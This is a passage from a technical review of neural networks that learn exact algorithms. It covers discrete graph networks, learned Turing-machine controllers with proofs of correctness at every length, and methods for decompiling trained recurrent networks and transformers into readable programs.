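A node that takes one message at a time cannot average its neighbors' values in a single step, as softmax attention easily can. Some algorithms in the larger CLRS-30 benchmark include operations that the discrete network cannot perform in one step. Others need additions to the design, such as a state for the whole graph or a way to combine different kinds of numbers. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova cannot guarantee that training will find the right transitions from every starting point, although they found training fairly robust in practice.

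The need for hints is a larger drawback, since producing them requires a working program for the algorithm. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) explains that hints should contain enough information to guide the network without unnecessary complexity, and that finding such hints is not trivial.

*From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* adapted the design to sorting and found that even correct hints at every step may not be enough. Insertion sort takes one value at a time and moves it left, swapping it with its neighbor until it reaches its place. In the discrete version, the positions form a chain, and each has one of six states that mark roles such as "the value being inserted". The design supplies the result of every comparison, so the network learns only when to swap two values and how to move the roles. After training on sequences of length 16, the network sorted every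 test sequence of length 64 and 128.

The difficult part was recognizing when a value had reached its place. The next position in line has to respond to this, but the final comparison may happen far away in the chain, so an extra node collects information from every edge and sends a summary to all positions. When this node was not trained directly to indicate whether the insertion had finished, the network sorted 0% of sequences, even at length 16. The network was still trained on the correct states and values at every step, and the comparison results contained all the necessary information.

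Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's proof does not directly apply to this network. The extra node uses softmax attention over all the edges, so its message can vary with sequence length and does not come from a fixed finite set.

### Learning without hints, and the case for few states

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also tried to train a network to perform breadth-first search from final answers alone. They varied the graph sizes, the number of states, the annealing schedule and the length of training, but no model reached a perfect validation score. Mohsenvand reports that the discrete network, without hints, got 79% of nodes right on 64-node graphs.

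The researchers found that the best models with k node states tended to use them to number the layers around the source, with one state for each distance. Most of the correct pointers were in the first k layers. With enough states, such a model might pass every validation test on shallow graphs, but it would still fail on deeper ones.

A network with only two node states cannot number layers this way. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova argue that if a network with two node states and two edge states is perfect on sufficiently varied validation graphs, it must be correct on graphs of any size. This is because a network with few states has few possible rules. With k states, the table for nodes has k² entries, each with k possible values. Two states allow 2^4 = 16 tables, so a varied set of small graphs can rule out the wrong ones. Eight states allow 8^64, or about 6 × 10^57, and some of the wrong ones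 fail only on deep graphs.

The researchers relate this argument to minimum description length, the principle of choosing the rule that fits the data and takes the fewest bits to write down. The two-state table takes 4 bits and the eight-state table takes 192. As *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains, at most 2^b rules can be described in b bits or fewer, so there are few short rules to choose among. If the correct rule takes b bits, a number of examples proportional to b/ε is enough to reduce the error rate to ε. Like Xu and colleagues' theorem, this result does not cover graphs larger than those in training.

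*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) describes two earlier studies by Lan and colleagues that support the principle. In one, recurrent networks trained to minimize description length learned several formal languages perfectly. The other trained LSTMs on strings of a's followed by equally many b's. Penalties on the absolute or squared size of the weights did not lead to the correct rule, even though some setting of the weights would have implemented it perfectly. Only description length had its minimum at the correct solution. An absolute-value penalty had worked for Nerem and colleagues, but their layers already had the form of the algorithm.

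Finding the shortest rule is the main difficulty. Lan and colleagues' method failed on balanced brackets of two kinds because its search did not find a solution. The number of states is a whole number, so gradient descent cannot reduce it directly.

It is also unclear how to measure a network's description length. Counting the same number of bits for every weight makes a large network look complicated even if it can be compressed greatly. The theoretical ideal is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, but no algorithm can compute it in general. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) develops a theory of transformer training objectives that would approach this ideal.

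### Discrete networks trained from answers alone

Mohsenvand did train discrete networks without hints. As in FloydNet, each pair of items (i, j) has a state, which the network updates by considering each possible third item k. The fully discrete version counts how many k pass one learned test on the pair (i, k) and another on the pair (k, j). It passes on only yes-or-no comparisons between these counts, and rebuilds its state at every step from those comparisons and the input. Training uses hard tests from the start instead of annealing, and calculates gradients by straight-through estimation, which treats each hard test as if it were a smooth curve.

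One experiment separated the effect of hard attention from that of exact comparisons. Networks were trained to find the highest-priority item in sets of at most 16 items. An ordinary softmax network was right on 17.6% of sets with 4,096 items, and switching it to hard attention after training raised this only to 36.3%. Its learned scores had small errors, which mattered once thousands of priorities lay close together. The discrete network compared the priorities directly and was right on at least 99.95% of sets at every size up to 16,384. Hard attention can only be as accurate as the scores it compares, which is a good reason to keep numbers out of the learned states.

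Another task, 2-SAT, was to decide whether a list of conditions such as "x or not y" can all be true together. After training on problems with at most 16 variables, three networks made one error in total on problems with 500 variables. An earlier network, trained with a higher learning rate and more steps than it needed, learned a rule that found contradictions only up to about 24 to 31 implications deep. Spare steps may allow the same kind of limited solution as spare states do.

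Mohsenvand also proved some of these networks correct at every input size. They received statements about who is whose parent and answered whether one person is an ancestor of another. Training used up to 16 statements and only yes-or-no answers. A language model had already read the sentences, and the proofs take its output as given. Each trained network amounted to a finite table, but there were no hints to say what its states meant. Two checks on the table replaced the comparison with a known algorithm:

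- **When the answer should be no.** Every such family maps onto one small template with two kinds of people, the first person's descendants and everyone else. Any value the network switches on for a pair in the real family also switches on for the matching pair in the template. If the network answers no on the template, it must answer no on all these families.
- **When the answer should be yes.** Extra statements can switch more values on but never switch one off, so it is enough to check a single chain from ancestor to descendant. The check looks for a set of values that the network rebuilds whenever it joins two shorter chains. A chain of L statements then needs about log₂ L steps plus a constant.

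All 23 networks that had learned the task passed both checks, and the proof checker Lean confirmed the result for nine of them. The checks rejected the five networks that had not learned it. One of these five was right on all 3,000 random test families if it ran until its state stopped changing, but within its allotted steps it gave wrong answers on chains of four or more statements.

The proofs assume that nobody is their own ancestor and that each statement and question names two different people. The networks also store a state for every pair of items, and the work per step grows with the cube of the number of items. Mohsenvand had to design the template and the chain argument for this question, whereas Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's enumeration works the same way for any algorithm their network can express and whose transitions are already known.

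## Small learned controllers with an external memory

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's network applies one small transition table at every node of a graph simultaneously. A Turing machine needs only one copy of such a table. Its controller has finitely many states and moves over an unlimited memory. At each step it reads the symbol in the current cell, writes a symbol there, moves to a neighboring cell and changes its state. A learned system can work the same way, with a small network as the controller and an ordinary data structure as the memory. Because the data stay outside the network, the network can be the same size for every input.

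*Differentiable Exact Learning*, by Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, is the most complete attempt to learn such controllers and prove them correct. The memory is a two-dimensional grid. For each task, the researchers first wrote a correct controller by hand, which they call the expert. To add two binary numbers written in one row, the expert works as follows:

1. It walks right to the plus sign, steps back, and puts a marker in the row below, under the last digit of the left number.
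2. It walks to the end of the right number, erases the last digit, and carries that digit back along the lower row to the marker.
3. It moves up, adds the digit to the one above the marker, and passes any carry to the left.
4. It shifts the marker one cell to the left and repeats steps 2 and 3 until no digits of the right number remain.
5. It erases the plus sign and the marker, and stops.

Computing 1 + 1 this way takes 26 steps. The expert has 11 states and uses two of them to remember whether the digit it is carrying is a 0 or a 1.

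### Two earlier designs

*Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015) introduced the Neural GPU, whose memory also grows with the input but which has no separate controller. Each memory cell holds a list of numbers, and all cells update together from their neighbors by the same learned rules. For an input of length n, the network repeats these updates n times. After training on binary numbers of up to 20 bits, it added and multiplied much longer numbers without any observed error. However, according to *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (2017), Kaiser and Sutskever trained 729 models to find one that generalized well.

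*Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) reported the kind of error that Zhou and colleagues later found in transformers. Most models that passed random tests failed on carries of more than about 20 places. Random binary sums almost never contain such carries, because the chance that a carry travels k places is only 2^−k. Adding long carries to the training data did not solve the problem. Models trained on 20-digit numbers usually handled carries of 20 places but not of 30.

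Price and colleagues also trained a decimal addition model from 1,121 different random starting points and measured how long a carry had to be before the model was wrong more than half the time. This length was between 7 and 9 digits for 94% of the models and 112 digits for the best one. A rough extrapolation suggested that finding a model that could carry across 1,000 digits would take 200 million training runs. A multiplication model with less than 1% error on random 100-digit numbers could multiply 2 by 2 but fail when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it.

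The controller in the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, which Reed and de Freitas introduced in 2015, is a recurrent network. It reads a few cells of a scratch pad through movable pointers and calls small subprograms from a list, such as one that adds a single column of digits. In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (2017), Cai, Shin and Song kept this architecture but changed the training examples so that the addition program handles one column and then calls itself to do the rest.

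This change made a proof possible, because the architecture clears the controller's hidden state at every call. Each call therefore starts from the same state and lasts a fixed number of steps, however long the numbers are, so only finitely many situations can arise within it. Cai and colleagues listed them all, ran the trained network on inputs that produce them, and checked every step against the correct program. It follows by induction over the calls that the network correctly adds numbers of any length. They also proved that the learned versions of topological sort, quicksort and a variant of bubble sort work on inputs of any size.

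On addition, the version without recursion also made no errors up to 5,000 digits, the longest length tested. But its hidden state persists across all the columns, so there is no finite list of situations to check. On bubble sort, the two versions' test results differed. After training on lists of two items, the recursive version sorted every test list of 90 items, while the version without recursion sorted only 6.7% of lists of three.

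The drawback is that the training traces must specify which subprogram to call at every step, its arguments, and when to return. Someone must already have divided the algorithm into recursive parts, and the network learns that division instead of finding its own. Training on answers alone requires other help. Abolafia, Singh and colleagues (2020) trained a controller with a tape on answers alone in *Towards Modular Algorithm Induction*, but they supplied ready-made basic operations and an oracle that stopped the run once the right answer was on the tape.

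### What the learner sees

The traces in *Differentiable Exact Learning* contain less information than those of Cai and colleagues but more than answers alone. For every step, a trace gives the symbol the expert read, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved, but not the expert's internal state.

The missing information matters in step 2 of the addition procedure. While the expert carries a digit along the lower row, the trace repeats "read a blank, write a blank, move left", whether the digit is 0 or 1. The two cases differ only when the expert reaches the marker and adds the digit. To predict that action, the network has to learn on its own to remember the digit.

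The theoretical argument for using traces goes back to a 1967 theorem by Gold, which *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) restates and extends. In Gold's setting, a learner receives examples of an unknown function one at a time, in an order that eventually includes every input. It outputs a hypothesis after each example, and succeeds if it settles on the right function after finitely many mistakes. Gold proved that if the examples contain only inputs and outputs, no algorithm succeeds for every computable function, because for any learner, some computable function makes it change its hypothesis forever.

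Papazov and Flammarion proved that traces remove this barrier. If the learner knows that the traces come from a Turing machine, the problem reduces to learning a finite-state machine that produces outputs.

Gold's theorem concerns a single learner that must work for all computable functions, so it does not explain why networks trained on answers so often fail at addition. Papazov and Flammarion also showed that answers are enough if the function is known to lie in a class with a time limit, such as the functions computable in polynomial time, which include addition and multiplication. Their learner searches through machines in order of size, which takes more than exponential time. Even with traces, no learner can guarantee success on every Turing machine if the total length of the traces is polynomial in the machine's number of states.

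### A controller made of matrices

The network in *Differentiable Exact Learning* is a differentiable finite-state transducer, or DFST. (A transducer is a finite-state machine that also produces outputs.) Its hidden state h is a list of d numbers. For every symbol x that can appear on the grid, it has three trained matrices, A[x], B[x] and C[x]. When it reads the symbol x_t, it computes

h_t = A[x_t] · h_{t−1},

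write scores = B[x_t] · h_{t−1},

move scores = C[x_t] · h_{t−1}.

It then writes the symbol with the highest write score and moves in the direction with the highest move score.

The parity machine shows how matrices can act as a transition table. Let h = (1, 0) stand for the state E and h = (0, 1) for O. The matrix A[0] leaves h unchanged, and A[1] swaps its two entries. In the same way, a DFST with d numbers can reproduce any controller with d states, using only zeros and ones as weights. Matrix products generally depend on the order of the matrices, so a DFST can also track rearrangements of objects, which diagonal state-space models cannot do in general. Because the update consists only of matrix multiplication, a computer can combine the matrices for many steps in parallel during training.

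However, a trained DFST rarely looks like such a table, because training doesn't favor the readable version of a network over equivalent ones. If R is any invertible matrix, replacing every A[x] with R·A[x]·R⁻¹ and adjusting the other weights to match gives a network with different weights and, apart from rounding, the same behavior.

The softmax variant addresses this by passing each column of every matrix through a softmax, so column j of A[x] gives the probability of each possible next state when the controller is in state j and reads x. The columns of B[x] and C[x] do the same for writing and moving. This makes the weights easier to interpret but harder to train. On decimal arithmetic, the softmax variant could not fit even very small training sets, because its probabilities quickly moved close to 0 or 1, where gradients nearly vanish.

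### From 3 digits to 5,000

Training adjusts the weights so that the scores at each step match the expert's choice. The table shows the ordinary DFST's results. For each task, the researchers tried nine training schedules, which differed in the number of updates and in how gradually the learning rate rose at the start. The last column shows how many schedules passed every test at the greatest length.

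| Task | Weights | Training traces | Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers tested | Schedules that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 891 | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 8,227 | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Binary multiplication | 5,280 | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 3 of 9 |
| Decimal multiplication | 162,108 | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 2 of 9 |

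To pass, a controller had to match every action of the expert, including the final stop. Adding two numbers of 5,000 nines each takes 50,070,010 steps, and multiplying two numbers of 1,000 nines each takes 15,012,991. An earlier version of the work, *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2025), had reached 3,850 digits in binary addition and 180 in decimal multiplication before the tests filled the computer's memory.

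Because of the Neural GPU's failures, the tests included numbers that repeat a single digit as well as ten random pairs. All nine binary addition schedules passed the random tests at 5,000 digits, but four failed on repeated digits. More training did not always help. One binary addition run handled repeated digits up to length 2,630 after 200,000 updates, only 1,062 after 300,000, and 5,000 after 400,000.

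This result does not depend on the controller's matrix form. The researchers also trained a plain recurrent network and a gated one on the two binary tasks, with the same kinds of traces and the same grid, and the selected runs of both reached the maximum test lengths. All these controllers can track a state over many steps and keep the data outside the controller. The DFST also did not need exactly as many dimensions as the expert had states. On binary addition, DFSTs with 8, 11, 14 and 17 dimensions reached 5,000 digits, and only the one with 5 dimensions did not.

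### A controller that runs other programs

The researchers also trained a controller to be an interpreter for Turing machines. The grid contains a table describing a Turing machine, with the machine's input below it. The expert, which has 15 states, looks up the row for the simulated machine's current state and symbol, carries out the instruction in that row, and repeats. The controller can jump directly to any of three special symbols, so it needs fewer steps to move between the table and the input.

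A DFST with 4,335 weights learned this from 75 traces of five programs, run on inputs of at most five symbols. The tests used inputs of 500 symbols and ten kinds of program, five of which had not appeared in training, including programs for reversing and copying a string. The controller matched the expert at every step of every test, the longest of which took 15,316,822 steps. For two kinds of program, the simulated machine also grew with the input, so the controller had to read much larger tables than any in training.

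When the controller is an interpreter, a single proof that it follows every table it receives covers all the programs that anyone might run on it. Users still need to check separately whether a particular program does what they want, but that program is already explicit, so they don't have to recover it from weights.

### Two ways to extract a finite machine

The researchers first reduced a trained controller to a finite-state machine so that they could prove properties of it. They did this in two ways, neither of which used the expert's states.

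The first, metric extraction, works on the ordinary DFST and resembles van Rossem and Saxe's treatment of parity, except that it also groups hidden states that are merely close together:

1. Run the trained controller on sample inputs and record every hidden state, the symbol it read, its action and the next hidden state.
2. Link any two hidden states whose distance is at most ε. Each connected group becomes one state of the machine.
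3. If a group leads to several different groups on the same symbol, merge those groups.
4. If a group ever contains two different actions for the same symbol, the grouping is too coarse. Halve ε and start again.
5. Once the groups are consistent, remove redundant states with a standard algorithm.

The result reproduces all the recorded runs, and any transition that never occurred in them stays undefined.

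The second way applies to the softmax variant. The researchers continued training for 5,000 updates with an added penalty, which for each column of probabilities p₁, p₂, … is

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …).

For the column (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) the penalty is 0.46, and for (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) it is about 0.02. It reaches zero only when one entry is 1 and the others are 0. The weight of the penalty rose steadily from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵, so each column gradually settled on one option. Choosing the largest entry in every column then gives a complete transition table. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also gradually sharpened their network's choices, but by lowering a temperature.

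### Eight proofs of equivalence

Metric extraction produced machines for all five tasks, and sharpening produced them for the three that the softmax variant could learn. The researchers proved that each of these eight machines behaves exactly as its expert does on inputs of every length. Comparing the tables directly is not enough to prove this, because the extracted machines are larger than the experts.

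| Task | Expert's states | States after metric extraction | Checks in the proof | States after sharpening | Checks in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 11 | 22 | 50 | 17 | 52 |
| Binary multiplication | 32 | 61 | 130 | 52 | 201 |
| Decimal addition | 19 | 52 | 266 | – | – |
| Decimal multiplication | 108 | 182 | 1,509 | – | – |
| Interpreter | 15 | 44 | 160 | 28 | 162 |

Each proof divides the expert's work into phases, such as "carrying a 1 to the left". For each phase, it lists the expert's state and the extracted machine's possible states. It then checks, for every symbol that can occur in that phase, that both machines write the same symbol, move the same way, and enter matching states of the next phase. If this holds for every phase, by induction the two machines leave identical grids after any number of steps.

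For example, the expert for binary addition uses one state to carry a 1 to the marker and add it there. The machine from metric extraction uses three states for the same work: one for the first blank cell, one for the rest of the walk and one for the addition. While walking left, both write a blank and keep going when they read a blank. When they read the marker, both leave it in place and move up.

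These checks are finite, but someone must also show that no other symbols can occur, and this requires an argument about grids of every size. In the addition proof, the argument tracks what the grid contains after each round. If A is the left number and b₀, b₁, … are the right number's binary digits, starting from the last, then after k rounds the cells of the left number hold

A + b₀·2⁰ + b₁·2¹ + … + b_{k−1}·2^{k−1}.

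The marker's position and the remaining digits are equally predictable, and they determine what the controller can read next. After the last round, the cells hold the full sum, so the same argument also proves that the expert adds correctly.

OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra generated the proofs, and the researchers checked them. Published programs check the finite parts automatically. The arguments that cover all grid sizes are ordinary written mathematics.

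The proofs also show a gap that tests on typical inputs would not reveal. The interpreter from metric extraction has no transition for a blank at the first step, because none of the recorded runs began with one, so its theorem excludes empty inputs. The sharpened interpreter has a complete table, and its theorem includes empty inputs.

### From the extracted machine to the network

The eight theorems concern the extracted machines. *Differentiable Exact Learning* extends them to the networks themselves only under an extra assumption for each kind of extraction.

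Metric extraction relies on the assumption that no further run of the network, on any valid input, would change the extracted machine. The evidence for this is that the machine stopped changing as the researchers added more runs. For binary addition, it reached its final form at the fourth of 100 runs. For decimal multiplication, it was still changing shortly before run 1,870 of 2,000, so the evidence is much weaker.

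For the softmax variant, the assumption is about leakage. Ideally, the hidden state would have a 1 for the current state and 0 everywhere else, but in practice a little weight leaks to other states. Let ε be an upper limit on the total difference from the ideal hidden state, at every step of every run. Let μ be the smallest lead that the right action has over any other when there is no leakage, and let ρ be the largest rounding error in a score. Leakage can reduce the lead by at most ε, and rounding can change each of the two scores by ρ, so the network always chooses the right action if

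μ > ε + 2ρ.

After sharpening, the largest entry in every column of the arithmetic controllers exceeded 1 − 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, so μ is close to 1. But ε has to hold for runs of unlimited length. If a ten-millionth of the weight leaked at each step and never returned, ten million steps would be enough to eliminate the lead, and adding two 5,000-digit numbers can take fifty million steps. Some softmax controllers completed runs of that length without error even before sharpening, which suggests that leakage does not build up this way, but nobody has proved this for these networks.

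### Why no general test length exists

Testing cannot replace these proofs, because there is no general way to calculate how long the tests would have to be. The m + n − 2 bound for finite-state machines assumes that both machines read the same string, whatever they do, but a controller on a grid reads symbols that depend on what it wrote earlier. Its expert and its extracted machine may differ harmlessly on sequences that could never occur in a real run, and whether a sequence can occur depends on the whole computation.

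*Differentiable Exact Learning* proves that no algorithm can take any two controllers and return a length L such that agreement on all inputs up to L guarantees agreement on all inputs. The proof uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, and which no algorithm can decide in general:

1. Take any Turing machine N and an input w for it. Build two controllers that, on an input of length n, both simulate the first n steps of N running on w.
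2. If N stops within those n steps, the two controllers end with different actions. Otherwise they end with the same action.
3. The controllers therefore agree on all inputs exactly when N never stops.
4. If an algorithm could calculate L, running both controllers on every input up to length L would reveal whether N ever stops. That is impossible, so no such algorithm exists.

In the 2025 version of their work, Papazov and colleagues said they relied on random tests because comparing Turing machines is undecidable. But that lemma, like the similar result for C-RASP, does not rule out a proof about one particular pair, and each of the eight proofs is about one such pair.

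### Wrong controllers that fit all the training data

The researchers also built controllers that show how little the training data determine. The one for binary addition has 14 states, three more than the expert. The extra states count the digits of the left number as the controller first moves across them. If there are at most three, it continues exactly as the expert does. At a fourth digit, it stops without finishing the sum, so on 1111 + 1 it goes wrong at the fourth step.

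This controller matches the expert's complete trace on all 196 pairs of binary numbers with at most three digits each, counting leading zeros. A similar controller for binary multiplication has 38 states, compared with the expert's 32, and stops at the sixth digit of the left number. Even the full set of traces within the training lengths could not have ruled out either controller, so the choice between controllers like these and the expert depends on the inductive bias.

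In these experiments, the bias usually favored rules that kept working. The larger softmax controllers had two or three times as many dimensions as the expert had states, more than enough to represent the wrong rules. Five of the six larger configurations reached 5,000 digits on binary addition, and five of the six reached 1,000 on binary multiplication. The researchers do not know whether the two that fell short had learned anything like the constructed rules.

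The researchers have not yet characterized this bias. A preference for machines with fewer states, like the one Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's argument relies on, would favor the 11-state expert over the incorrect 14-state controller. But the machines the researchers extracted from successful addition networks had 22 and 17 states, more than the incorrect controller. If training prefers simple solutions here, the number of states in the extracted machine is not a good measure of simplicity.

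## Turning a trained network into a readable program

Papazov and colleagues extracted a machine with 182 states for decimal multiplication. Its transitions can be checked one by one in a proof, but a reader who saw only its transition table would have trouble recognizing multiplication. A program can be much shorter, because one formula can replace many rows of a table.

Researchers can get a readable program from a trained network in two ways. They can restrict the architecture before training so that the weights convert directly to code, or they can train an ordinary network and then decompile it, translating its weights into code. The restrictions make training harder, while decompiling usually gives only an approximate description of the network.

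### Formulas from recurrent networks

Michaud and colleagues automated decompilation for recurrent networks, and their method produced the parity and addition programs described at the start. It has four steps:

1. Search for the smallest network that solves the task without test errors.
2. Simplify its weights. As with a DFST, many different weight settings give the same behavior. The method picks a standard form in which the hidden units interact as little as possible, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
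3. Convert the hidden states to whole numbers or bits. If a hidden unit takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, each value is 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so the method relabels them 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. List how these labels change at each step and search for the simplest formulas that reproduce the list. Researchers call this search symbolic regression.

The second step, simplification, can determine whether the extracted program is readable. In one task, the network had to sum the last five numbers. Without simplification, the extracted program had five variables with updates such as b − c − d − e + x + 480, where x is the new number. With simplification, the program stored the last five numbers and added them up.

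For binary addition, the hidden states formed four clusters, enough to represent two bits. The method tries all 24 ways to label the clusters with pairs of bits and keeps the labeling that gives the shortest program. In that program, one bit is the output digit and the other is the carry.

The benchmark had 62 tasks, each requiring a network to turn one or two lists of 10 or 20 numbers into a new list. Michaud and colleagues included only tasks that their networks had learned perfectly, so the benchmark measures how well the method extracts programs, not how well the networks learn. The method produced a correct program for 32 tasks. The language model GPT-4 Turbo wrote correct programs for 30 after seeing example lists, but failed on 13 of the 32 that the method solved. That comparison dates from January 2024 and is weak evidence about current models.

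Some extractions failed because noise in the hidden states put a few wrong entries in the table, and no simple formula fits a table with errors. Others failed because the network stored information as continuous quantities, as it did for majority voting. A correct program can also be needlessly complicated. The program for the AND of two bits keeps two variables and updates the first with a six-clause formula. Four clauses together only check that both input bits are 1. The other two can set the first variable to 1 when the bits differ, but the output is still correct because it requires both variables to be 1, and the second is 0 whenever the bits differ.

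*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) describes an algorithm that extends extraction to recurrent networks whose inputs come from a very large or infinite alphabet, such as lists of real numbers. Michaud and colleagues had also suggested extending extraction to transformers.

### Transformers designed to become code

At each position, every layer of an ordinary transformer adds its results to the same list of numbers, called the residual stream. Different pieces of information overlap in this list, so a single number may have no meaning of its own. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) avoids this overlap by giving each piece of information its own named variable.

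*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) explains the layout, in which every position holds m blocks of k entries, one block for each input variable, and a single 1 in each block marks which of k possible values the variable has. The rest of the network is restricted too. An attention head learns which variables to read and which values match, then either copies a value from one matching position or adds up numbers from all of them. A feed-forward layer acts as a lookup table. Finally, a classifier computes a weighted score for every possible answer and picks the answer with the highest score.

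Training starts with soft choices and anneals them until they are discrete, as in Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's graph network. Software then converts the trained network into a Python program. Friedman and colleagues reported that their modified transformers did about as well as standard ones of similar size on small algorithmic problems. They used ordinary code-analysis tools to find the causes of errors.

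*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to arithmetic. In its Discrete Transformer, each variable is a single real number, and every new result goes into a new variable. An attention head can only copy a number from another position. Small feedforward networks, usually with two inputs each, do the arithmetic, and the output is a weighted sum of the variables.

The extraction method tests whether each attention head nearly always copies from a fixed distance back, or from the largest or smallest number in a recent window. For each small feedforward network, it records the inputs and outputs and fits a formula to them by symbolic regression. It then starts from the whole model's output and replaces each variable with its definition until only the original inputs remain.

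One task was to compute the parity of the last two bits, x_t and x_{t−1}. The extracted code, with duplicate terms combined, was

V = 3.57 · (x_{t−1} − 0.41) · (x_t − 0.41) − 0.61,

output = −0.56 · V + 0.17 · x_t + 0.17 · x_{t−1}.

Multiplying this out and rounding the coefficients gives

output = x_t + x_{t−1} − 2 · x_t · x_{t−1}.

If both bits are 1, the result is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and if only one is 1, the result is 1. A person would easily recognize parity in the second formula, but probably not in the first.

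Zhang and colleagues tested 29 tasks, mostly from the benchmark for recurrent networks, after leaving out tasks whose rules their formulas could not express. Of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers, the extracted programs solved 20 perfectly after rounding. Their accuracy on the other four was 99% for binary addition, 98% for balanced brackets, 67% for division by three and 2% for motion in a magnetic field. The recurrent method had solved 21 of the same 24. The Discrete Transformer also produced accurate programs for five tasks with continuous values, such as a moving average. The recurrent method cannot handle tasks of this kind.

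Changing the architecture changed the extracted algorithm. To find the larger of the last two numbers, the network normally computed

x_{t−1} + max(0, x_t − x_{t−1}).

When the researchers removed the feedforward networks, an attention head learned to copy the larger number instead. In a task that simulates a spring, the usual program was y_t = y_{t−1} − y_{t−2} + x_t. When they hid the two latest outputs, the network learned y_t = −y_{t−3} + x_t + x_{t−1}, which is the first rule substituted into itself.

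Under these restrictions, each head copies one value and each small network combines two, so a task that needs information from many positions may require more layers as the input grows. The conversion is less direct than for Transformer Programs, because it replaces heads and feedforward networks with patterns and formulas that fit recorded data.

### Errors in readable programs

In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained 2,160 Transformer Programs on nine tasks to find out how much the readable code helps. Earlier evaluations scored each output symbol separately. The table also gives the share of answers that the best model on each task got entirely correct.

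| Task | Symbols right (%) | Whole answers right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram (how often each value occurs) | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Sorting | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Reversal | 99.96 | 99.79 |
| Brackets of one kind | 99.89 | 98.60 |
| Brackets of two kinds | 99.35 | 95.75 |
| Double histogram (how many values are equally frequent) | 98.41 | 97.45 |
| Addition with position hints | 91.52 | 39.66 |
| Ranking values by frequency | 82.89 | 16.45 |
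| Addition | 75.12 | 2.73 |

The inputs were small: at most seven values, two numbers of up to two digits, or 15 brackets.

Even the program with the perfect histogram score had an error. The task is to replace each number with how many times it appears in the input, so 1, 5, 1, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1. Given seven 4s, the program should output seven 7s, but it output seven 6s. The cause was visible in the code. One rule matched every position that held a 4 and correctly counted 7 matches, but the classifier could choose only among the answers 1 to 6, because no training example had required a 7. Such examples are rare, since only 6 of the 279,936 possible inputs of length seven repeat one value throughout.

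Lee and colleagues then added training examples with large counts and trained five new networks. They ran each on all 335,922 inputs of one to seven values, and none made an error. This test verifies the networks for inputs of these lengths without requiring anyone to understand how they work.

The retrained code still used an unexpected algorithm. For an input of seven 4s, the count of 7 made the classifier favor the answer 6 over 7. But the program also added up the counts at all seven positions, and the total, 49, favored 7 strongly enough to reverse the order. A hand-written solution would only look up the answer for that count.

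Programs for ranking values by frequency were harder to understand. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct output is 4, 3, 1, but one program output 4, 4, 1. It had counted the four 4s correctly. But at the second output position, this count lowered the score for 3 by 8.6 and the score for 4 by only 1.4, which left 4 with the highest score. A slightly larger network, trained on more data with more ties, gave a program that output 4, 1, 1 because of a similar error with another correct count. Each program had more than 2,000 lines of Python, and Lee and colleagues could explain individual errors but not the whole ranking method.

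Studying the failures did not always lead to a repair. Adding examples with large counts to the sorting data raised the average number of failures from 11 to 48 out of 19,530 inputs. After about 30 retraining runs with various data, one network sorted every input correctly. Better training data raised the share of correct sums to 76%, but the resulting addition program still gave 31 for 19 + 22.

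Making the choices discrete also caused errors. At one point during training on addition, a network got 90.5% of whole answers right with soft choices, but the program extracted at that point got only 14.2% right. On the double histogram task, all five networks in one experiment exceeded 99.8% with soft choices, but only one was perfect when training ended. An architecture that makes programs easy to extract can therefore also make it harder for training to reach a correct one.

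### Rewriting an ordinary transformer

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers of the same type as GPT-2, an early language model, without changing the architecture. They then translated the trained networks into D-RASP, a variant of RASP that uses softmax attention. Their method first rewrites the entire network as a program and then removes as much of the program as it can.

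The rewriting relies on the fact that a transformer's internal values are mostly sums. At the start, the list of numbers at each position is the sum of one part that depends on the symbol and one that depends on the position. An attention head scores a pair of positions by multiplying their lists together through a weight matrix. Multiplying out the two sums gives four terms:

- symbol with symbol,
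- symbol with position,
- position with symbol,
- position with position.

Each term becomes one "select" line, and its weights form a readable table. For example, each entry in the symbol-with-symbol table is the score for one pair of symbols.

The head then takes a weighted average over positions. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the method can store the average of the symbols and the average of the positions as separate variables. If all weights are equal, the first variable is each symbol's share of the input so far. The method repeats this procedure through the later layers, with a separate variable for every route that information can take. Feed-forward layers become functions of these variables.

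Layer normalization prevents this from being exact. Most transformers use this operation to keep numbers in a stable range. It divides the list at each position by its standard deviation, which depends on every part of the sum, so the parts no longer separate. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that using a fixed divisor instead would barely change the network's behavior, and call this the linear layer-norm assumption. They prove that if a fixed divisor changes nothing, the D-RASP program computes exactly the same function as the transformer.

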